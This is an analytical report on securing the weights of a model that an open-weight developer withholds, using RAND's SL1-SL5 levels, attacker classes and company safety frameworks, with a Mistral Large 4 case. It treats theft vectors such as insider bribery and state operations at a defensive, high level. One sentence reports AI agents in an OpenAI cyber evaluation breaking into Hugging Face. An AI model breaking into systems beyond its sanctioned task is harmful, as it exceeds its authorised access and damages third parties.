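# Securing a withheld model at an open-weight AI developer: what RAND's security levels would demand

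## RAND's five security levels and the case of a withheld model

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its time, take up terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's consent. An open-weight developer is a company or laboratory that normally publishes its weights for anyone to download. Other developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell only access to the model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which receives requests and returns the model's answers.

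*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting weights from theft. Each level is meant to withstand a class of attacker, from an amateur working for a few days to the most capable states in their highest-priority operations. The levels are for weights that a developer wants to keep private. At an open-weight developer, these are the weights of a withheld model, a trained model whose weights the developer has decided not to publish, for a time or indefinitely, because of its risks.

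### Why theft undoes the decision to withhold

A developer cannot take back published weights, because deleting the original page does not remove the copies on other people's machines. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, copies spread quickly after a release, and it takes little skill or money to make them behave in ways the developer never intended. The Centre says that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts thousands of variants from which people have deliberately removed every safeguard. A developer that learns of a danger a month after release can warn people and release a safer successor, but the first version stays in circulation.

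Someone who steals a withheld model gets the same file that publishing it would have given them, so theft and publication share two consequences. The first is that the thief can strip out the safety training, which Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, ranked above the loss of expensive intellectual property. The second is that the developer loses any say over who uses the model and for what.

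A thief who has the weight file needs little else to run the model, and running it costs far less than training it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a trained model. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and might be able to infer that from the weights. If the developer made the withheld model by further training an already released base model, the architecture is normally public anyway. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run it and extract value from it without doing any research.

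The one real difference between theft and publication is that publication gives everyone the weights at once, while an intelligence service that steals them may well keep them to itself. A developer that withheld a model for fear of what amateurs would do with it might consider such a theft less bad than a release. But the thief decides whether to keep, sell or post the weights, and posting them would have the same effect as the release the developer decided against.

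RAND's security levels do not apply to a model that its developer has made publicly available, because "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". They begin to apply to an open-weight developer when it withholds a model. A closed developer has had a commercial reason to guard its weights since its first model, but a developer that planned to give its weights away may have built few of the necessary protections. There is little guidance for developers that release some models and withhold others. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on the highest security level, confined her talk to closed weights and called open weights "a whole other situation".

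Two of RAND's technical assumptions may also not hold for a withheld model. RAND assumes that the weights are very large, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. This is true of a frontier model but less so of one small enough to fit on a laptop. RAND also assumes that customers need online access to the model, which limits how far the developer can isolate it. An open-weight developer may be able to isolate a withheld model further than the companies RAND had in mind could, because it doesn't have to offer the model to the public.

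The scheme covers only theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND does not address how to protect training data, source code and architecture, or how to prevent sabotage of the model and misuse by people with legitimate API access.

### The five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the resources behind a single operation. Its five classes look like this:

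| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
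| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to develop |

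The titles are only examples. Where a title and a definition conflict, RAND uses the definition. It treats the classes as thresholds on a continuum, with each class including the capacities of those before it.

RAND's OC categories classify operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence service can appear at both OC4 and OC5, depending on how much it wants the weights. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers operations against the few targets that the most capable states prioritise. The budgets cover only the specific operation, and a state that already has the tools and access pays far less for one more theft than an outsider starting from nothing.

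OC3 includes both a criminal gang, which has money and tools but starts outside the building, and a disgruntled senior researcher, who has neither but starts inside. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap. A developer aiming for SL3 therefore needs both sets of defences.

### The five levels

Each security level is the protection a system needs against the class of attacker with the same number. RAND also describes a benchmark for each level, a list of the minimum measures it expects of a system at that level. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

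| Level | RAND's definition: a system that ... | What the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | Ordinary good practice: access controls, multifactor login, commercial security products, a cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", where the attacks take moderate effort or have no particular target | The same good practice everywhere in the organisation, weights on servers only, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
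| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying difficult, an insider threat programme (screening, training and monitoring of staff), overlapping defences |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | Isolated storage, hardware that caps how much data can leave, processors that keep data encrypted outside a sealed area, a security team with experience of state attackers |
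| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", where the attackers are the institutions with the greatest cyber capabilities | A network with no connection to the outside world, supervision of everyone who goes near the weights, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says that a system at the first four levels "can likely" stop the attackers, but that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system does, which is a much weaker statement. A state that runs more than a hundred OC4 operations a year spreads them over many targets, but a system that stops "most" of them, as RAND puts it, will not stop them all.

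The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND names as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A withheld model at SL2 therefore has some protection against outsiders but hardly any against the developer's own staff. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

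### How RAND arrived at the benchmarks

RAND's report relies mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. The 32 were fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government national-security specialists, six figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations, and two insider-threat specialists. RAND also drew on academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press accounts.

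RAND used these to list 38 attack vectors, the distinct routes by which someone might get at weights. It included an attack if it could find a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. RAND sorted the 38 into nine categories. Four are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (bribing, blackmailing or planting people).

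The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The experts assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if reaching them took further steps. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated mean. RAND discarded claims that known cases contradicted.

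RAND's rule is to put each measure in the benchmark for the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it counters. For example, bribing staff scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it belong at SL3. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for the first three classes and 3 for OC4, so under this rule a developer needs to defend against planted recruits only from SL4 upwards. RAND revised the resulting lists over several rounds with the experts to allow for overlapping defences and for measures that only work together.

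A score of 1 still leaves an attack some chance of success. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance and someone makes five independent attempts, at least one succeeds about two times in three. RAND warns that repeated attempts add up in this way, but the threshold applies to a single operation. A developer that expects many attackers of the same class therefore has reason to go somewhat beyond the benchmark for that class.

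RAND gives other reasons to think its scores are too low. Several national-security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of highly resourced state operations, so any estimate from known cases will undercount them. The analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND expects protection to be significantly harder for a developer in a country whose intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations. Open-weight developers work under many governments, and for some of them the state best placed to take the weights may be their own.

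### What the benchmarks leave open

RAND says its benchmarks are meant to inform a security team's decisions, not to serve as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A team may reach the same goal by a different route, but RAND says it may not trade one kind of protection for another. Excellent software security does not make up for an unlocked server room, and a forgotten copy of the weights on a weaker machine can undermine every other protection. RAND chose concrete lists because general frameworks let each organisation define its own needs, which can leave two companies with very different ideas of what "secure" means. RAND accepted the risk that staff may work through the list and neglect a weakness specific to their own systems.

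The scheme also doesn't specify which level a given model needs. It links security measures to the attackers they would probably stop, and the developer has to decide which attackers to defend against.

The lists are well supported for SL1 and SL2, on which the experts largely agreed. On SL3 they disagreed over details, such as whether to set the level slightly higher or lower, or to add or drop a few measures. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some experts at one extreme thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while some at the other thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The first view implies that SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of effort, and the second that SL5 offers no real protection against the attackers it is meant to stop.

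The scores show the same pattern. The experts gave similar answers about conventional hacking and attackers up to OC3, but their answers varied widely on physical entry, suppliers, human intelligence and state operations. They disagreed most about measures that would slow down work, such as drastically cutting the number of people with access or capping outgoing data. They mostly agreed that nobody knows the answers for attacks specific to AI.

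Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted a second panel, of 20 experts, on a related problem and found a similar split. The experts agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about costly measures at the top. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought it essential. This suggests that the disagreement comes partly from the professions' different experience, which secrecy keeps them from sharing. A developer that hires advisers from only one profession will probably get a confident answer, whichever profession it chooses.

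### Work since 2024

Two documents from 2026 build directly on RAND's scheme. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) proposed a first set of draft controls for the highest level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side includes about 100 people from AI companies, government security and data-centre operators. Their threat model uses RAND's OC5 attacker, with the same thousand people and billion dollars, but they want to protect more than weights, including research software and the integrity of the models. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft lists its gaps, including uncertainty about whether a private company can vet its staff well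 enough without government help. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, has proposed a national programme in the United States towards the same level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

In July, RAND published a report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that extends the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It lists 44 attack vectors and adds a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, renaming the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish the two. An organisation can choose a different level on each scale, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods. This suits an open-weight developer that has already published its methods and only has weights left to protect.

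Both documents leave the choice of security level to the developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but decline to say which insights deserve that protection. Thiergart and colleagues apply their draft to models that pass certain capability thresholds, which each organisation sets for itself.

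## Deciding which security level a withheld model needs

Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker, so a developer that picks a level is deciding whom it means to keep out. Four questions lead from a particular withheld model to a level:

1. What harm could a thief do with the weights?
2. Which attackers would want the weights enough to mount an operation for them?
3. How long will it be before someone openly publishes an equivalent model?
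4. How long will the hold last?

The harm and the attackers determine the security level. The two periods determine how long the developer has to maintain that level, whether the developer can reach it in time, and sometimes whether a lower level is enough.

### Answering the four questions

The developer needs to know whether the danger grows with the number of people who have the weights or whether one capable holder is enough. A model that explains how to make a known weapon is dangerous mainly when many people have it, because a state that wants such weapons can hire experts. A model that can do AI research is dangerous even if only one rival with a large data centre has it. If the danger comes from wide access, the developer has to worry about anyone who might post or sell the file, including people who have no use for it themselves. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably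 two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, both open-weight developers.

To assess attackers, RAND suggests finding the operational capacity class that best fits the operation the developer fears, then adjusting for any differences. Attackers' motives matter as well as their skill. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to a press report that RAND cites, so even a very large intelligence service has to choose its targets. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to publish gives such a service a reason to target the developer.

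The security level a model needs matches the highest class of attacker that would both want the weights and, by stealing them, lead to the harm that withholding the model is meant to prevent. If that class is OC3, the model needs SL3. A more capable attacker who meets only one of these conditions doesn't raise the level.

A published model is equivalent if it matches the withheld one in the capability that led to the hold. General rankings are a poor guide to this, because two models with the same overall score can differ a good deal in virology and hacking skill, so the developer has to run its own dangerous-capability tests on the published models.

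A short hold gives attackers less time. Operations at OC3 and above take months, so an attacker starting from nothing would not finish within a three-week hold. But RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that settle into a network and stay there, go undiscovered for years. A group already inside when training ends can copy the weights that week. The hold also starts before the announcement, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training produces a usable model.

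How long the model will be withheld also limits which security measures the developer can put in place. RAND recommends spending on the next level only once the current one works well. It makes an exception for organisations that need to climb several levels within a few years, because they may have to start the slowest measures of the higher levels while still completing the lower ones.

### What current frameworks recommend

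Several AI companies have published policies that link the protection of a model's weights to its capabilities. Anthropic describes the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model passes a certain capability level, the company introduces stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve safety policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds and eleven include measures to secure weights. The dangers the policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

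Two of the companies name RAND levels. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) recommends a level for each of its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. For misuse, it adds its own level, "2+", which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, and attack exercises that imitate advanced groups. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as a higher standard than before.

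Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. RAND levels appear in its industry-wide recommendations. The main thresholds of the two policies that bear on stolen weights are these:

| Policy | Capability | Security recommended | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
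| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to manage a theft at OC3 |
| Google DeepMind | Greatly assists high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want it, but defenders can automate and society can adapt |
| Google DeepMind | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and social defences are possible |
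| Google DeepMind | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | A thief could go on to build stronger models, but the gain comes from more than the weights |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automates the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far stronger models |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Individuals and small teams should not become much more dangerous |
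| Anthropic | Replaces the scarce experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | Depends on the strongest plausible attackers |
| Anthropic | Automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields, including AI | Roughly SL4 | Depends on the strongest plausible attackers |

These recommendations bind the companies that made them less than the table might suggest. Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the benchmarks, so its SL3 need not include every measure on RAND's list. It also allows itself to accept a lower level of security if its protection matches what others give similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections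 will set the pace.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice takes a different approach. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Signatories define measurable tiers for each such risk, and according to the text METR quotes, these must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For security, each signatory sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the signatory should expect given the model's capabilities.

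The Code doesn't mention RAND's levels, but its minimum is close to the aim of SL3 because both cover insiders and non-state outsiders, the attackers in OC3. An appendix lists the measures, which include protecting unreleased weights, hardening the interfaces to them and defending against insiders. A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. These duties cover a withheld model until the developer publishes its weights or securely deletes them. They don't apply if a more capable model is already available for download.

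### A short hold before a planned release

On 6 October 2026 Mistral, a French open-weight developer, opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API and said it would release the weights about three weeks later. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* gave the release date as 27 October. Mistral, which had promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, put them on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. It had withheld them for 23 days after opening the preview.

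Mistral used part of that time for security testing. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* says that Mistral monitored use of the public preview and automatically blocked malicious requests, and that the company also set up a private API on which leading security companies and state authorities could test the model's cyber abilities in more depth. Cybernews reports that the version for these testers had fewer safety restrictions. Training was still under way, and CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* says that the version Mistral released was an upgrade on the preview.

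SL2 is enough for a hold as short as Mistral's. Someone who stole the weights on the first day would have had them only 23 days before everybody else. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, news.at reports, and the thief could have used that time to look for vulnerabilities with the same tool as the selected defenders, which would have reduced the defenders' head start. But few attackers would put much effort into achieving that. A state has little reason to run a year-long operation to steal a file that will soon be free, and a criminal gang that starts from outside would probably still be trying when the download appeared. An employee could take the weights more easily, but would gain little by leaking what the company was about to give away.

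This conclusion depends on the release being certain. If the developer is holding the model back to find out whether it is safe to publish, someone who steals it in the first week could publish it before the developer has decided. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told CNA that "it's impossible to contain access" once the model is out, and that is equally true if a thief releases it. RAND suggests that developers might apply stricter measures by default to potentially risky models that haven't been assessed. A developer whose tests might lead it to cancel the release should protect the weights from the start at the level they would need if the results were bad. For a model with strong cyber abilities, that probably means SL3, which takes longer than three weeks to set up and so must be ready before training ends. Mistral announced its release date before the outside testing,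 so it evidently expected to publish.

The release also leaves open how other versions of the model should be secured. news.at reports that partners such as Orange Cyberdefense get access to a specialised variant. If Mistral keeps that variant's weights private, it is a withheld model built on a published one, and the argument based on a short withholding period doesn't apply to it. It is also unclear whether the EU's security duties applied during the 23 days, because news.at found nothing in Mistral's documents about whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk.

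### A model that helps novices with weapons or attacks

Suppose a developer withholds a model indefinitely because it would let people with little training make a known biological weapon or carry out serious cyberattacks. The danger comes from wide access, so the developer has failed if even one copy reaches a public website.

SL2 isn't enough here because it doesn't cover insiders, and an insider who wants to publish the weights needs neither money nor hacking skill. This is a particular problem for open-weight developers, because their staff are used to handling weights that will soon be public, and some may believe the company was wrong to withhold this model. Outsiders can also get the weights through staff. RAND's experts thought an OC3 attacker would more likely than not succeed with bribery at an average technology company.

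Google DeepMind argues against going much further. It says the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal weights at the level of OC3. This is a good argument about a novice who has to steal the model himself, but it is weaker if a gang steals the weights and sells them, or if an employee posts them, because the novice then only has to download a file. Google DeepMind allows for insiders in its 2+ level, which covers nearly the same attackers as SL3. But it reserves for SL3 the measures that stop any one person from reaching the weights alone, harden infrastructure and prevent data from leaving. When a single copy is enough to cause the harm, these are the most important measures to include.

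SL3 is therefore the right level for this model, although it is stricter than either company recommends for roughly the same capability. The developer judged the model dangerous enough to withhold, so it would make little sense to leave the weights where one unhappy employee could leak them.

Moving to SL4 means defending against foreign intelligence services. Eight of the 38 attack vectors on RAND's list are probably infeasible for every class up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so SL4 requires new kinds of defence as well as stronger versions of the old ones. If all that the model offers is help for novices with known weapons, a state has little to gain from it and SL3 should do. Several findings would change that:

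- **The model helps experts make new weapons.** Anthropic draws this line where a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists, to make weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A state weapons programme would want such a model.
- **Its cyber abilities would be useful to an intelligence service.** Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model like this but expects defenders to adapt. That is harder during a hold, when most defenders don't have the model either.
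- **The hold will last for years and no published equivalent is in sight.** Each further year gives intelligence services another chance to pick this developer as a target.

A state that means to keep a stolen model to itself may still lose it, because intelligence services also have leaks. RAND's examples of breaches at well-defended organisations include the CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained. If a state has its own reasons to steal the model, the developer should also consider the risk that the state's copy leaks.

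### A model that can automate AI research

The two companies agree most closely about a model that can do the work of AI researchers. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 once a model can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 once its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or once AI progress is twice as fast as before and automated research is probably part of the reason. A thief could use such a model to build a better one, then use that one to build another. This requires only one holder with enough computing power, so the risk remains even if the thief is a state that would keep the weights secret.

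Google DeepMind sets the lower level, SL3, for a model that speeds up AI research without fully automating it. It expects most of the acceleration to come from models working together inside a company's own processes, which a thief with only the weights would lack. An open-weight developer may not be able to rely on this, because a thief can download the rest of the system if the developer has published its training methods and the software its models use to carry out research tasks. A developer that has done so has reason to start preparing for SL4 when its model reaches the acceleration threshold, rather than waiting until the model can fully automate research.

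SL4 would probably not be enough. Anthropic wants developers to show that the theft of weights would not make anyone, including people backed by the leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 isn't meant to stop those states' top-priority operations, and a model that can automate AI research is an obvious target for one. Such operations belong to OC5, so by the rule above the model needs SL5.

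The draft SL5 standard's timetable, however, puts that level two or three years away. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious research projects on withstanding the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it doesn't think existing methods are enough. SL4 is the highest level that a developer can realistically plan for now. A developer that trains such a model today should treat SL4 as a minimum and assume that a leading state might still steal the weights if it made them a priority.

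Insiders here include senior staff. Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a malicious chief executive, or the engineers with the most privileged access, from using such a model to cause a catastrophe. These controls would change how a small laboratory runs if a few founders can access everything. The laboratory would need the controls in place before training, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as the model works.

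### If rivals will soon publish an equal

The main objection to strict security is that it wastes money when someone else will soon publish a model just as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Building an SL4 facility could easily take longer than that, and by the time it was ready, anyone might be able to download a model with the capability it was meant to protect.

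This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm that a theft would add to what people can already do with other models. The frameworks include a version of it. Google DeepMind says that higher security brings little benefit if a model can do nothing meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker protection, and the EU Code exempts a model that is less capable than one already available for download. Both compare the model with ones that already exist, so a forecast that somebody will publish an equally capable model in four months doesn't satisfy either condition.

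The lag figures also give a poor forecast for many withheld models, because they measure how far the best open-weight model trails the best model of any kind. Suppose a closed company's model acquires a dangerous capability in January and the leading open-weight developer matches it in May. If that developer publishes its model, the lag is four months. If it withholds the model, the public has to wait until another open-weight developer catches up and publishes. That might happen in June or the following year, and the lag figure doesn't show which, because it doesn't measure the gap between the leading open-weight developer and the runner-up.

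The objection is therefore weakest when the withheld model is the most capable open-weight candidate. Withholding it lengthens the lag for as long as its weights stay secure. The benefit would last only a few weeks if two or three rivals were close behind, but it is much larger if the nearest rival is half a year behind or might also withhold its model.

Mistral Large 4 shows how the answer can differ between capabilities. news.at reports that Mistral claimed the highest score among Western open-weight models on a general index of model ability, with Chinese ones ahead of it. For most purposes, people could already download something at least as good while Mistral was still holding the weights. But its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the model was better than the Chinese ones in some areas, including cybersecurity, though Cybernews reports that he did not say which models or tests he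 meant. If he was right, no open-weight model matched it in cybersecurity, where theft would have done the most harm.

A delay of four to seven months has some value against cyberattacks, even if an equal model is certain to follow, because defenders with early access can use the time to find and repair vulnerabilities. The value of a delay is harder to judge for biological weapons, because countermeasures take longer and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Neither lag figure specifically measures capability related to biological weapons.

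The objection is also somewhat circular, because if every developer neglects security in the expectation that others will publish or lose an equivalent model, the prediction comes true. Google DeepMind acknowledges this problem, saying that its recommended levels will be effective only if the entire field adopts them. A single open-weight developer can't solve this, but it can avoid treating its own weak security as evidence that security was pointless.

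The objection does hold once an equivalent model is available. The developer can then lower the protection or publish its model, so it should keep testing new open-weight releases to notice when this happens. If a developer has no SL4 facility and expects its model to be unique for three months, building one for that model alone makes no sense, because the facility would not be ready in time. It might still be worth building for later models, since the developer will otherwise face the same problem with each of them.

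### When the attacker may be the developer's own state

Matching an attacker to one of RAND's classes to find the required security level doesn't work for the government of the country where the developer is based, because the scores mostly describe a foreign service working in secret. RAND therefore warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. In such a country, an SL4 system might stop most foreign services but offer much less protection against the domestic one.

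A government can act openly on its own territory. RAND's list of attack vectors includes armed break-ins, military takeover and pressure on the organisation, which are all far easier for a state at home than abroad. A government may also be able to use the law, for instance to order a company to hand over the weights or to forbid it to tell anyone. Encryption and guards do little to protect the weights if the people with the keys have to obey an order to hand them over.

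The developer therefore has to decide separately how to treat its own state. Some governments will be customers or partners. Mistral gave state authorities access to the less restricted version of Large 4 and, according to Journal du Net, signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January. A state that can use the model through an approved interface has less reason to take the weights, though it may still want a copy that the company can't monitor or switch off.

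The highest levels are hard to reach for a developer that fears its own government. A company would probably need national-security help to reach SL5, and that help would come from its own country's agencies, which would learn in detail how the defences work. Anthropic suggests that developers need not defend against actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, but a government that can take the weights by force can choose how far to comply with such a regime.

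Keeping the weights in another country would put them out of reach of a raid at home, but it would expose them to that country's government and would not protect staff and managers still living at home. A developer that needs protection from its own state should decide what to do before it trains the model, because afterwards the only sure protection is to delete every copy.

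## Controlling copies of the weights and access to them

A developer can't protect a withheld model until it knows how many copies exist, and a developer that was preparing to release the model has probably made several. Before a release, engineers convert the weights into formats that other people's software uses, make compressed versions for smaller machines, upload files to a model hub, and send them to companies that will host the model from the first day.

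### Finding every copy

RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, the developer's own use of the model, a public API, and installation at another organisation that runs the model independently. An open-weight developer has to add the release process. The benchmarks don't mention staging areas or model hubs, so parts of this table apply their general rules to places that RAND did not discuss:

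| Where copies collect | At SL2 | At SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research servers | Allowed with encryption and logging, if the developer blocks or regularly searches for stray copies | Only in a few centrally managed stores |
| Laptops and workstations | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Staging area for a release | Allowed on the developer's own servers, under the same rules | Delete, or move into a central store |
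| Private repository on a public hub | Not allowed, because staff must connect through the internal network | Not allowed, because an outside service holds the weights |
| Cloud provider | Allowed in an ordinary guarded data centre | Allowed on a network dedicated to sensitive data, on machines that no other customer uses |
| Hosting partners | Not allowed, because only relevant employees may have access | Not allowed |
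| Outside evaluators | No copies, for the same reason | They may use the model through a permitted interface |

The inventory has to cover training snapshots and compressed versions as well as the final file. A snapshot saved late in training may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Compressed versions count as full copies because RAND assumes that a model still performs decently at 4 bits per weight. Searching by file name or checksum will miss copies that an engineer has converted to another format, so the developer should also look for very large files and ask the people who worked on the release which copies they made.

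The developer should first switch off any automatic step that publishes or distributes the model. It can then withdraw partners' access and ask them to delete their copies, but it can't reliably check that they did. If a hosting company received the weights before the hold began, the model is only as secure as that company keeps it, however well the developer protects its own copies.

Private repositories on public hubs need particular attention because they are so convenient that staff may not think of them as copies. Weights stored in one are also only as safe as the hub itself. According to METR, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

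A developer can also hide marks in the weights that help establish where a stolen file came from. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested such marks in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* and found them inexpensive and reasonably robust. If each authorised copy carried a different mark, a leaked file might also show which copy had leaked. The marks only help after a theft, when the weights may already be public.

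### Storage rules, and the release habits they end

At SL2, the developer may store the weights only on servers with built-in access control and encryption, and nobody may copy them "such that they become an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". Staff can therefore no longer try out a release candidate on a laptop or personal workstation.

The developer encrypts the stored weights with at least 256-bit encryption and keeps the keys in a key management system, software that holds keys securely and releases them only to authenticated users. Unencrypted weight files on a shared drive and passwords saved in a release script are no longer acceptable. Managed keys also help a developer that has lost track of old encrypted copies, because destroying the key to a copy makes it useless even if nobody can find it.

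Staff must log in with a hardware security key for every sensitive action or at short intervals, such as every 60 seconds. They must work from the internal network or connect to it through a VPN, and the system records each action in a log that nobody can edit. A team that shares one account for uploading models can't meet these rules.

At SL2, the whole development team may have access to the weights, and RAND accepts that researchers may make copies on other internal servers. Each copy must meet the same requirements, and the developer must block copies that don't or search for them regularly.

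Under SL3, the weights stay in a small number of central stores, perhaps one each for training, research and use, and researchers can no longer make another copy for an experiment. The machines that hold the weights or their keys are not used for less secure work or for other organisations. An open-weight laboratory that runs everything on one shared cluster would have to set part of it aside for the withheld model.

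A developer may use a cloud provider at SL3. RAND's example of a suitable network is AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for sensitive government work, so a developer outside the United States would probably need an equivalent. But the benchmark also bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and RAND doesn't explain how this fits with renting machines. The most likely reading is that the provider may house the machines as long as it holds no encryption keys. Even then, the weights are normally unencrypted in memory while the model runs. Hiding them from the machine's owner requires confidential computing, which RAND adds at SL4. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists confidential computing as work for the field to do.

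Under the ban on third-party access, the developer can no longer send early copies of the model to hosting companies or makers of model-running software. Outside evaluators cannot receive copies either, but they can send requests through an interface that the developer controls or work on site.

At SL3, RAND also says that sufficiently capable models should have no separate API that bypasses the usual limits and monitoring. Mistral's private API for outside testers, on which Large 4 reportedly had fewer safety restrictions, would be hard to reconcile with this rule. Yet testers can't measure a dangerous ability if the model refuses the requests that would reveal it. A reasonable compromise is to relax the refusals for named testers but keep the logging, the request limits and the checks for attempts to extract the model.

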